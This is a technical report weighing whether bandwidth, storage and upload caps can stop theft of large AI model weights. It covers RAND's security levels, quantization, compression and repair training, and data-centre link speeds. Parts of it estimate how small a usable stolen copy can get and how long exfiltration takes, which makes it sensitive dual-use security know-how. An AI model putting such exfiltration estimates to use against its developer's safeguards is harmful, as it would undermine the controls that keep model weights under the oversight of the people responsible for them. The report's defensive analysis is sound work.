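# Physical bandwidth and storage limits on exfiltrating large model weights

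## Why the size of model weights might protect them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, converts text into numbers, uses the weights to transform those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result back into text. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the design of those layers) can run the model on their own hardware.

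The weights of the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes, far more than most secrets worth stealing. Some security researchers think defenders can use this size to protect the weights. If defenders cap how much data can leave a site, a thief might need years to exfiltrate the weights (move them out without permission), even with full control of the computers inside.

### What a thief gains and where the copies sit

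Training is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the finished model costs very little by comparison, which RAND estimates at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who gets the weights therefore skips the data collection, the research and thousands of GPU-years of computing, and pays only the running costs.

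When model weights are stolen, the financial loss may be the lesser harm. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, argued that the greater harm comes afterwards, because whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. No one can recall a leaked copy, and RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

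A developer usually has many copies of a model's weights. During training, the weights sit in the memory of a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, and engineers save snapshots to storage. Once the model is in service, each group of inference servers (the machines that answer users' requests) needs its own copy. RAND also lists copies in research environments, in internal use, and with customers who run the model on their own premises. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some weights still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to scale that back. A size-based defence that caps one building's data link does not protect copies kept elsewhere.

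### Bits, bytes and transfer time

A bit (b) is a single 0 or 1, and a byte (B) is eight bits. Kilo, mega, giga and tera stand for a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion. Capacity is how much data a device can hold, and storage makers quote it in bytes. Bandwidth is the most data a link can carry per second, and network engineers quote it in bits, so the factor of eight is easy to forget. RAND gives the example of a server that may return at most 400 kilobytes an hour, which is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second.

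The time a full copy takes to leave over a link is

T = S / (R × f)

where

- T is the transfer time in seconds;
- S is the weight size, meaning the number of bits that must leave for a usable copy to exist outside;
- R is the bandwidth in bits per second;
- f is the usable share, the fraction of outgoing traffic that could carry weights instead of legitimate data.

The running example is a model with one trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in 16 bits, a common uncompressed format. Its size S is 10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 TB.

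| Bandwidth (R) | Thief uses the whole link (f = 1) | Thief uses 1% of it (f = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 51 years |
| 889 b/s (400 KB an hour) | 570 years | 57,000 years |

A fast link can transfer 2 TB in less than half an hour, so weights of that size are hard to move only if someone keeps R or f small.

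The formula treats both as constant and assumes that no data has to be resent. It is also of little use for weights carried out on a hard drive, where the limits are the drive's capacity and the number of trips.

The same limits give much less protection to smaller secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would pass through RAND's 400-kilobyte-an-hour interface in about a third of a second, and a one-megabyte password file or piece of source code would take two and a half hours. RAND notes that an engineer could carry a model's architecture out in their head. Thiergart says that algorithmic secrets, the research insights behind a model, can amount to "a couple lines of code". Secrets this small are stolen more or less as soon as the intruder has read the file, so defenders have to put nearly all their effort into preventing access. Weights take longer to transfer, which leaves a gap of length T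 between access and loss.

### Where the idea comes from

RAND assumes throughout its analysis that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, reach terabytes and will grow, which makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". It describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop. Limits on output start at SL3. The last column below applies these limits to the running example, pessimistically assuming that a thief could use the entire allowance.

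| Level | Attackers it should stop | Limit on output | Time for 2 TB to leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | None | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | One option for staff who run their own code on the weights: under 1% of weight size a year | Over 100 years |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware cap on all network connections together, for example 5% of weight size a year | 20 years |
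| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 50 GB a month from a completely isolated network, by any route | 40 months |

The SL5 limit looks laxer than the SL4 limit, even though SL5 is the strictest level. This is partly because RAND set the SL5 limit in gigabytes, so it equals 5% a year only for a 12 TB model. The SL5 limit also covers discs and paper as well as cables, several people must approve anything that leaves, and an SL5 system must meet all the SL4 requirements too. RAND doesn't present the percentages as settled, and says that setting the SL4 threshold accurately needs more research.

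RAND reports a "heated debate" about output limits among the experts it interviewed. Some called them an extremely useful tool that need not hamper legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming that work. The report gives no way to tell which side was right, and the answer probably depends on how much data a given system has to send.

SL5 was out of reach when RAND wrote its report. Nevo, the report's lead author, later repeated the point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, saying that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and stressed that this was her own estimate.

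In February 2024, between RAND's interim report of 2023 and its final report of May 2024, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2024) proposed a defence based mainly on the size of the weights. *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*, which also appeared as Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggests capping the total amount of data that inference servers may ever send out. The cap would be too low for the weights to get out but high enough for the service to keep running.

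Such a cap is attractive because it should hold even after an attacker has taken over all of those servers. Keeping a skilled intruder out of a large computer system is very hard, and counting the bits sent over a cable is much simpler. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that the idea would cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would be at least a useful line of defence.

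### The argument in five premises

A size-based defence needs all of the following to be true:

1. A usable copy of the model is large.
2. Every way out has a bounded rate or capacity, and the defender controls the bound.
3. The output that the owner has to send is small compared with the weights.
4. A thief can use only part of that output.
5. Someone notices the theft, or the model loses its value, before the copy is complete.

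Any one of the five premises can fail while the other four hold. In the formula, the first premise is about S, the second and third are about how low the defender can keep R, the fourth is about f, and the fifth is about how long T has to be.

**A usable copy is large.** A thief may need much less than the full file on the developer's disk. RAND advises defenders to assume 4 bits per weight even if the model uses more, because 4-bit versions perform decently. At that precision, the running example shrinks to 0.5 TB and every time in the tables above falls to a quarter. Part of a model might also be dangerous, so RAND recommends adding a further margin and planning for an effective size at least ten times smaller than the one in memory. It also concedes that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous to release.

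**Every way out is bounded.** Karvonen (2024) notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights can leave a data centre physically, "such as a hard drive going out the front door", or through the internet connection. The connection is the sole exit only if physical security is perfect. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes bribed staff, portable devices planted on site and extra copies with weaker protection, and a limit on the main cable prevents none of these. Missing a route is worse than misjudging S or f, because a wrong estimate of either shortens T by a factor that a stricter cap can offset, while no cap applies to a route that nobody measures.

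**The owner has little to send.** Disconnecting the site would make R tiny, but RAND assumes that commercial models must be available online, and the answers customers pay for are outbound data, so the cap can't go below what the service needs. If the cap is on the total, no full copy can leave as long as D × f is less than S, where D is all the data the site sends while the model is worth stealing and f is the thief's share of it. The defence works even if the thief gets almost all of the data when D equals S, but the thief's share must stay below 1% when D is a hundred times S.

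Supporters of upload limits acknowledge this dependence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one reply calls it a "core assumption" that total outflow and weights are of comparable scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that caps the data leaving an isolated "weight enclave", requires other controls wherever the model is not substantially larger than the output it must send.

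**A thief can use only part of the output.** Customers expect real answers and would notice worse service if stolen data displaced too much of the traffic. That keeps f below 1, but a small share of a very large flow can still be enough. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion imagined 128 bytes leaking in each user session from a model of 0.64 TB. The theft would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion sessions a month.

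Delay protects the weights only if the thief is caught or the model loses value before the copying finishes. Anthropic, which described its limits on outbound traffic in *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025), relies on detection. Unusual bandwidth use triggers a block, and the company expected to lower its rate limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being caught. RAND also counts on the model ageing, since a copy that takes years to arrive is less useful. Both arguments depend on people and markets as much as on bandwidth, so a technically sound cap can still fail if nobody notices the thief and the model stays valuable.

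Modest errors also compound, because the quantities in the formula multiply. Suppose a defender has a 100 Mb/s link, counts 16 bits per weight and believes a thief could use 1% of the traffic. The defender would calculate that exfiltrating the weights in the running example takes 185 days. If 4 bits per weight are enough and the thief can use 10% of the traffic, it takes less than five days.

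## How many bytes make a usable copy

A size-based defence only makes sense if the weights are large. Their size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose neither number for their best models. The best public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take up 5.6 TB, but the downloadable files total only 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The model is still close to the best closed models on some tests. In the benchmark table on its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable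 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where Kimi K3 scores 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scores 53.3%.

### Number formats

Computers store weights in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few bits give the exponent (a power of two that sets the number's rough size), and the remaining bits give the mantissa (the number's significant digits). The usual 16-bit format, BF16, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. FP8, a family of 8-bit formats, halves the file size but has less range and precision.

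Four bits allow only 16 values, too few to cover both the large and the small weights in a model. 4-bit formats therefore also store scales, numbers that each multiply a block of weights. Kimi K3 uses a 4-bit format called MXFP4. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper about a small model trained in a related format, explains that MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 weights. Each scale takes 8 bits, so MXFP4 uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight.

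At 4.25 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 1.49 TB, slightly less than its published size. The difference is probably due to weights stored at higher precision. *Reading Between the Dots*, a 2026 interpretability paper, used a 4-bit copy of the earlier Kimi K2 and notes that this copy kept several components at 16 bits, including the attention layers, which let the model relate each token to earlier ones. If about 2% of Kimi K3's parameters are also stored at 16 bits, the calculated size matches the published one.

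At Kimi K3's ratio, the running example would take up 0.56 TB, compared with 0.5 TB at exactly 4 bits per parameter. The difference is small enough to ignore, so the rest of this report uses 0.5 TB as the 4-bit size.

A trillion parameters is no longer unusual. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* lists two Chinese models with 1.6 trillion, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and mentions MiniMax's plans for one with 2.7 trillion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral has released Large 4, which has the same number of parameters as the running example. The table also includes V4-Flash, the smaller model that DeepSeek describes alongside V4-Pro in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table's sizes are parameter counts multiplied by 16 or 4 bits, so real files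 will differ a little.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB |

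### Active parameters and training checkpoints

All four models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their weights at a time. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, so it uses fewer than 4% of its parameters on a given token.

The size of a usable copy depends on the model's total parameter count, not just on those 104 billion active parameters, which would fill only 52 GB at 4 bits. The selection of experts changes from token to token, so an answer of a few hundred tokens can draw on a large share of the experts in every layer, and nobody knows in advance which ones a new question will need.

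Training produces much larger files. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can resume training after a crash. A checkpoint contains both the weights and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them. A common set-up stores each 16-bit weight along with a 32-bit master copy and two 32-bit running averages based on the weight's recent adjustments. That adds up to 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the running example, seven times the size of the 16-bit weights alone. Other optimizers need less space. Muon, which DeepSeek adopted for V4, keeps only one running average.

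The extra 12 TB doesn't make the model harder to steal, because a thief can run the model without it. A thief who wants to train the model further can usually start with a fresh optimizer state.

A thief who already has an old checkpoint may need less data to get the new one. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) describes tests on successive 16-bit checkpoints of Amber, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Late in training, the difference between neighbouring checkpoints compressed to as little as 38% of its original size. At that ratio, an exact update of the running example would take 0.76 TB instead of 2 TB, but a complete 4-bit copy would still be smaller.

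### Lossless compression

Lossless compression makes a file smaller without changing its contents. It gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones, and it works well only if some values are much more common than others. The best possible average code length is the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the fraction of the data that has the value i. If all 256 possible values of an 8-bit field are equally common, H is 8 bits and this kind of coding saves nothing.

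The signs and mantissas of model weights are close to that worst case, but the exponents aren't. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), which introduced the compressed format DFloat11, reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur and that the 8-bit exponent field carries about 2.6 bits of information. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examines, the three most common exponents account for more than 67% of the weights.

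A 16-bit weight therefore holds about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits of information, so the best possible compression ratio is 16/10.6, or about 1.5. DFloat11 already achieves most of this reduction, shrinking files to about 70% of their original size with identical outputs. For the running example, the smallest possible size is about 1.3 TB.

A better lossless compression algorithm probably won't make the weights much smaller. *LCT* (2026), a paper on lossless compression during training, calculates that random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve would need 10.46 bits each in BF16, almost the same as real weights. Individual weights therefore look nearly random. An algorithm could still exploit patterns across many weights, but these measurements don't suggest that this would save much more space.

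Lossless compression saves less on files that already use fewer bits. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives a theoretical limit near 4.67 bits for weights in an 8-bit format, assuming they follow a particular family of distributions. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) cites worse results in practice, with already quantized files shrinking to 85–91% of their size or not at all. So a defender shouldn't multiply the factor of four from 4-bit storage by another 1.5 for lossless compression.

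### Quantization to 8 and 4 bits

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a smaller set of values. The original weights can't be recovered from the rounded ones, so whether the copy is usable depends on how much worse the model becomes.

Developers seem to regard the loss of accuracy at 8 bits as unimportant. On its page for *Mistral Small 4*, Mistral AI recommends the 8-bit version for the best accuracy. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the 8-bit version of its model, which needs at least 646 GB of memory, as the baseline for judging the 4-bit version.

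The 4-bit version of A.X K2 needs at least 370 GB. That is more than half of the 8-bit version's 646 GB, because only the experts are stored at 4 bits. Its average score over eleven benchmarks is 78.19, compared with 78.95 at 8 bits. It scored about 2.5 points lower on each of two mathematics tests but 1.2 points higher on one coding test, so some of these differences are probably noise.

Short benchmark questions may make 4-bit models look better than they are. Mistral warns users of the 4-bit version of Small 4 to expect lower performance on long inputs. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) tested models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and found larger losses on reasoning tasks than on general ones. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tasks at 4 bits. The much smaller Qwen3-4B lost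 more than 4 points on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better, which could make frontier models harder to defend because a compressed copy would remain more useful.

How much ability a compressed model keeps also depends on the rounding method. In tests reported in *LogbQuant* (2026), rounding to evenly spaced 4-bit values reduced models almost to random guessing, while unevenly spaced values preserved much more of their ability. A thief doesn't need to invent a good method, because several are public and developers increasingly quantize their own models. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from its first round of fine-tuning onwards, and DeepSeek stores the experts in V4 at 4 bits. NVIDIA (2026) also released a 4-bit version of an updated V4-Pro in August.

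When a developer already runs its model at 4 bits per weight, a thief can copy that version without quantizing it and get the same quality customers get. RAND's advice to assume 4 bits per weight looked cautious in 2024, but the largest open models of 2026 are already stored at that precision.

The same trend limits how much further a thief can compress the weights. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 makes a model four times smaller, but a thief can't get that reduction from a model already stored at 4 bits.

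### Below 4 bits

Accuracy falls quickly at 3 and 2 bits unless the model is trained to compensate for the rounding. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, reduced to 2 bits with a standard method, solved 4.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. After this training, it solved 78.3%. Even with the training, the 3-bit version stayed about 8 points below the 16-bit version on average.

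This kind of training starts from the full weights. A developer can do it easily, but a thief would have to do it inside the victim's data centre before sending anything out, which would take a lot of computing power on machines the victim may be watching.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) examines how reasoning models fail at 2 bits. Besides giving worse answers, the models often repeat themselves in loops, run out of their token budget or never finish reasoning. Detecting and interrupting the loops raised Qwen3-8B from 17.2% to 74.2% on MATH-500, and adding a planning step raised Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 87.2%. But the fix relies partly on running the 16-bit model, which a thief with only the 2-bit copy couldn't do.

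A thief short of bandwidth might also do better to steal a smaller model than to compress a larger one. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives average scores on eight reasoning tasks for a family of very small models called MobileLLM. The 350-million-parameter version takes up 175 MB at 4 bits and scores 54.4, while the 1-billion-parameter version takes up 250 MB at 2 bits and scores 41.6. The same might not be true of Kimi K3, which is thousands of times larger, because larger models may lose less accuracy at 2 bits.

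### Compression followed by repair

All of these methods aim to produce a model that runs efficiently while compressed, which a thief doesn't need. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a thief could compress the weights much more heavily, restore them to full size after the theft and then repair the damage with further training. The paper claims that this allows 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs".

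They tested this on two models and measured the results mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and repair budget | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Original score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
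| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The claim of 16 times compression rests on the result at 1.15 bits per weight, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a factor of 14. The result is still impressive, because the existing method that Brown and colleagues used for comparison scored 23.5 at that size, no better than guessing. Random weights given the same repair training also scored at chance level, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

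However, MMLU understates the damage to the repaired model, because a model can evidently keep choosing the right exam answers while becoming noticeably worse at predicting text. Brown and colleagues also measured the repaired model's loss on C4, a large collection of web text. This loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose from 3.28 to 3.69 at 1.15 bits. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, therefore rose by about 50%.

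The results for Qwen2-7B are much weaker. At 1.52 bits it lost 22 points, and at 3.01 bits the new method did no better than the existing one. This may be because its repair budget was twenty times smaller, or because the larger model is harder to repair. The experiment changed the model and the budget together, so it can't separate these explanations.

Brown and colleagues believe that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, could be compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They based this figure entirely on the mean squared error between the original and compressed weights, and did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models.

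There are good reasons to doubt that a low error at 0.1 bits would mean a working model. For independent random numbers from a bell curve, information theory gives the smallest possible mean squared error as

E = σ² × 2^(−2n)

where n is the number of bits per weight and σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. The error is 0.4% of the variance at 4 bits, 20% at 1.15 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. Real weights aren't independent, so a method that exploits patterns among them can beat this bound. But to get a nearly faithful copy at 0.1 bits, it would have to find that almost everything in the weights is redundant.

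A simpler possible explanation is that individual weights in larger models tend to be smaller numbers, and compressing smaller numbers gives a smaller squared error even if the relative error is no lower. Comparing the error with the variance of each model's weights would help show whether this is right, and testing the compressed model would settle it.

The cost of repair is unlikely to stop a thief who can afford to run a frontier model. Brown and colleagues used about 0.014% as many tokens to repair Qwen2-1.5B as Alibaba used to train it. If the same fraction were enough for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, the repair would take fewer than 5 billion tokens.

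It's less clear that repair would bring back what makes a frontier model valuable. Brown and colleagues trained on public text and instructions, and tested general knowledge and text prediction. Developers now put much effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks such as long coding projects by rewarding success. A thief doesn't have that training data, and low precision harms reasoning tasks most. Nobody has published a test of this method on a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, or on such long tasks.

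The next table applies these compression levels to the running example, over the 100 Mb/s link of which a thief can use 1%.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Transfer time | Evidence that the copy works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 TB | 185 days | It is the original |
| 10.6 | 1.3 TB | 123 days | Lossless, so outputs are identical |
| 8 | 1 TB | 93 days | Developers use 8-bit models as their standard |
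| 4 | 0.5 TB | 46 days | Small losses, and some of the largest open models use it |
| 2 | 250 GB | 23 days | Poor without retraining, much better with it |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 13 days | One 1.5-billion-parameter model, after repair |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 28 hours | Weight error only |

A defender should treat 0.5 TB as the size a thief can count on. A defender would also be unwise to assume that a copy of 150 to 250 GB is useless, because evidence from small models suggests otherwise and a determined state could spend heavily on repairing it. RAND advises planning for an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. That gives 200 GB for a 16-bit model, and the result at 1.15 bits is already smaller. The 12.5 GB figure is too speculative to plan around.

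These compression factors also depend on how many bits per parameter the original model uses. Kimi K3 uses about 4.5, so compressing it to 1.15 would make the files only four times smaller, rather than 14 or 16 times.

### Making weights harder to compress

If compression helps thieves, developers could try to train models that resist it. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B further on 100 million tokens, with a penalty for correlations between the rows of its weight matrices. Less correlated weights look more random, so a compressor has fewer patterns to exploit.

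The gain was only 3–10%, and the measurements were noisy. A gain of that size would add 15–50 GB to a 0.5 TB copy and one to five days to the 46-day transfer in the table. Brown and colleagues tried only one penalty on one small model, so a better method may exist, but it would need to be many times more effective to offset a reduction from 16 bits to 4.

Developers also have a strong incentive to make models that work at 4 bits. Such models need less memory and are cheaper to run, which is why Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 for that format. A developer who made a model that couldn't be usefully rounded would lose those savings on every copy it runs.

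### The worth of a partial copy

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. They don't test this, but the way models work gives it some support. Each layer takes its input from the one before, so a copy that ends halfway through the layers can't produce an answer.

Missing experts do less damage. Suppose a thief has 99% of the experts in Kimi K3, the missing ones are scattered at random, and the router uses all experts equally often. On average, only 1% of the selected experts would be missing, and the model might still work quite well, particularly after some repair training. Almost every token would need at least one missing expert, though. The chance that all 16 experts selected for a token in one layer are present is 0.99^16, or about 85%. Across all 92 layers with experts, the chance falls to 0.99^(16 × 92), which is less than one in a million.

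Experiments would have to determine where between 99% and 50% the model stops being useful. The repair results are a reason for caution, because Qwen2-1.5B kept most of its exam score after losing more than 90% of its bits. However, losing some precision in every weight damages a model differently from losing whole blocks, so success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

A defender could also transform the weights at regular intervals, changing the numbers but not the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo this with little computation for a single layer, but that recovering a whole model looked much harder. This defence might slow down a thief who takes months, but it wouldn't stop one who copies everything between two transformations.

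### Small models that matter

A thief might be content with a small model instead of a compressed version of a very large one. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks.

| Model | Size at 4 bits | Intelligence Index, late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
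| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 2 GB | 43 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 16 GB | 52 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 40 GB | 54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 118 GB | 57 |

The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, gets three-quarters of the largest one's score with less than 2% of the bytes. Index points don't directly measure usefulness or danger, and Qwen3-4B did badly on competition mathematics at 4 bits, so its usable size may be nearer 4 GB. Even so, size and capability are only loosely related.

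DeepSeek's two V4 models show a similar pattern at a larger scale. V4-Flash has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters, but when given more time per problem, it achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek also found it comparable on those tasks to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading closed models of late 2025. V4-Flash was weaker on factual knowledge and on the most difficult agent tasks, in which a model has to carry out many steps by itself.

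On some dangerous abilities, a smaller model can come very close to a larger one. CyberGym-E2E tests whether a model can find, reproduce and fix real security bugs. Stanciuc reports results from Mistral in which the trillion-parameter Large 4 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the same lighter line as V4-Flash, scored 76%. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 74% while GLM-5.3 itself scored only 29%, so factors other than size must have affected at least some of these scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests longer coding work, Large 4 led V4.1 Flash more clearly, 41% to 31%.

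These models are public, so no one needs to steal them, but they matter here because closed developers can presumably make small models that are at least as good. The largest models will probably remain the most capable, and the size argument still applies to them. A smaller model in the same building needs its own, much lower limit. RAND's example cap of 5% of weight size a year allows 100 GB a year for a 2 TB model, enough to exfiltrate a 16 GB model in about two months.

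## Accelerator memory and the links inside a data centre

Although a copy of 0.5 to 2 TB is much more data than a cautious site would let out, far more than that moves around inside the site. The copy must leave the memory of the accelerators (the chips that run the model) and cross several links to reach the edge of the site. A slow link anywhere on that route would delay a thief even if no one imposed a cap.

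Current hardware has no such link. NVIDIA's published specifications for its Vera Rubin NVL72 are a good guide because the system is now in full production. The system is a single rack, or cabinet, with 72 accelerators called Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) called Vera.

### The route from memory to storage

The weights of a running model sit in device memory, which is fast memory in the same package as the accelerator. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe how NVLink connects accelerators within a rack and how an InfiniBand or Ethernet cluster network connects servers in different racks.

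Each group of accelerators also has a host CPU with its own memory. Data reaches the host through PCIe, a general-purpose standard, or through NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's faster alternative. Network cards then pass the data to the cluster network, which leads to storage and eventually to the site's outside connection.

The table shows how long the running example of 2 TB would take to cross each link. Several of the speeds come from *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, an earlier technical description by NVIDIA.

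| Stage | Capacity | Speed in one direction | Time for 2 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device memory of one GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 0.1 seconds |
| NVLink, from one GPU to the others | – | 1.5 TB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| NVLink-C2C, from two GPUs to their CPU | – | 900 GB/s | 2.2 seconds |
| PCIe (sixth generation) | – | 128 GB/s | 16 seconds |
| Host memory of one CPU | 1.5 TB | 1.2 TB/s | 1.7 seconds |
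| Network cards serving one GPU | – | 200 GB/s | 10 seconds |
| Cluster network, one switch port | – | 100 GB/s | 20 seconds |
| Storage, through one BlueField-4 card | – | 100 GB/s | 20 seconds |

NVIDIA's quoted speeds for NVLink, NVLink-C2C and PCIe are totals for both directions. Copying weights out needs only one direction, so the table gives half of each quoted speed.

The storage row is the least certain. BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's networking and storage, can transfer at most 100 GB/s. The drives behind it may be slower, though Guo and Tomlinson note that large storage systems reach high speeds by reading from many places in parallel.

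These are all peak speeds, and the published figures can be lowered. NVIDIA earlier listed device memory at 22 TB/s, not 19.2 TB/s. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, had expected the first chips to fall short because memory suppliers were struggling to meet NVIDIA's target. The lower speed would delay a thief by about a hundredth of a second. Even at a tenth of its peak speed, the slowest link in the table would carry the weights in less than four minutes.

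### The slowest link and parallel transfer

While one piece of a file is crossing the network, the next can already be leaving device memory. A long transfer therefore runs at the speed of the slowest link on its route:

R = min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

where R₁ to Rₙ are the speeds of the individual links. In the table, the minimum is 100 GB/s, so the whole trip from device memory to storage takes about 20 seconds. If each link had to finish before the next one started, the times would add up to a little over a minute.

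Sending the same 2 TB over a 10 Gb/s connection to the outside would take 27 minutes, 80 times as long as over the slowest internal link. The internal links would limit the transfer only if the outside connection were faster than about 800 Gb/s.

Even then, a thief could get round a slow internal link by using several at once. If eight GPUs each hold a different eighth of the weights, each one has to send only 250 GB. At 200 GB/s apiece, they finish in 1.25 seconds instead of 10. In general, N servers that each send at rate r have a combined rate of

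R = min(N × r, C)

where C is the capacity of the first link they all have to share. Adding servers speeds up the transfer until that shared link is full. A single Spectrum-6 switch chip, which NVIDIA makes for the cluster network, has 128 ports of 100 GB/s each, so C is usually very high until the data gets close to the edge of the site.

### Why the internal links have to be fast

An operator could deliberately slow these links down, but that would make the model useless to its owner. To generate text, the accelerator has to read the active weights from device memory again for each new token or batch of tokens. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters per token, or 104 GB at 16 bits. One Rubin GPU's memory can deliver that much in about 5 milliseconds, but at 10 Gb/s it would take 83 seconds.

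The links between accelerators are just as busy. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that process a token may be on different GPUs, so the GPUs constantly send each other intermediate results. NVIDIA warns that links that are too slow leave GPUs idle and raise the cost of each token.

Training moves even more data. The accelerators work on different examples and then exchange gradients, the numbers used to determine how each weight should change. There is one gradient per weight, so at 16 bits per gradient, each training step exchanges roughly 2 TB, the size of the model itself. At 10 Gb/s, these exchanges alone would take five years over a training run of 100,000 steps.

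Checkpoints add to the load. A full training checkpoint of the running example takes up 14 TB, which one server could write in 140 seconds at 100 GB/s. At 10 Gb/s, writing it would take more than three hours. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a cluster limited to 10 Gb/s might never finish saving a checkpoint between failures.

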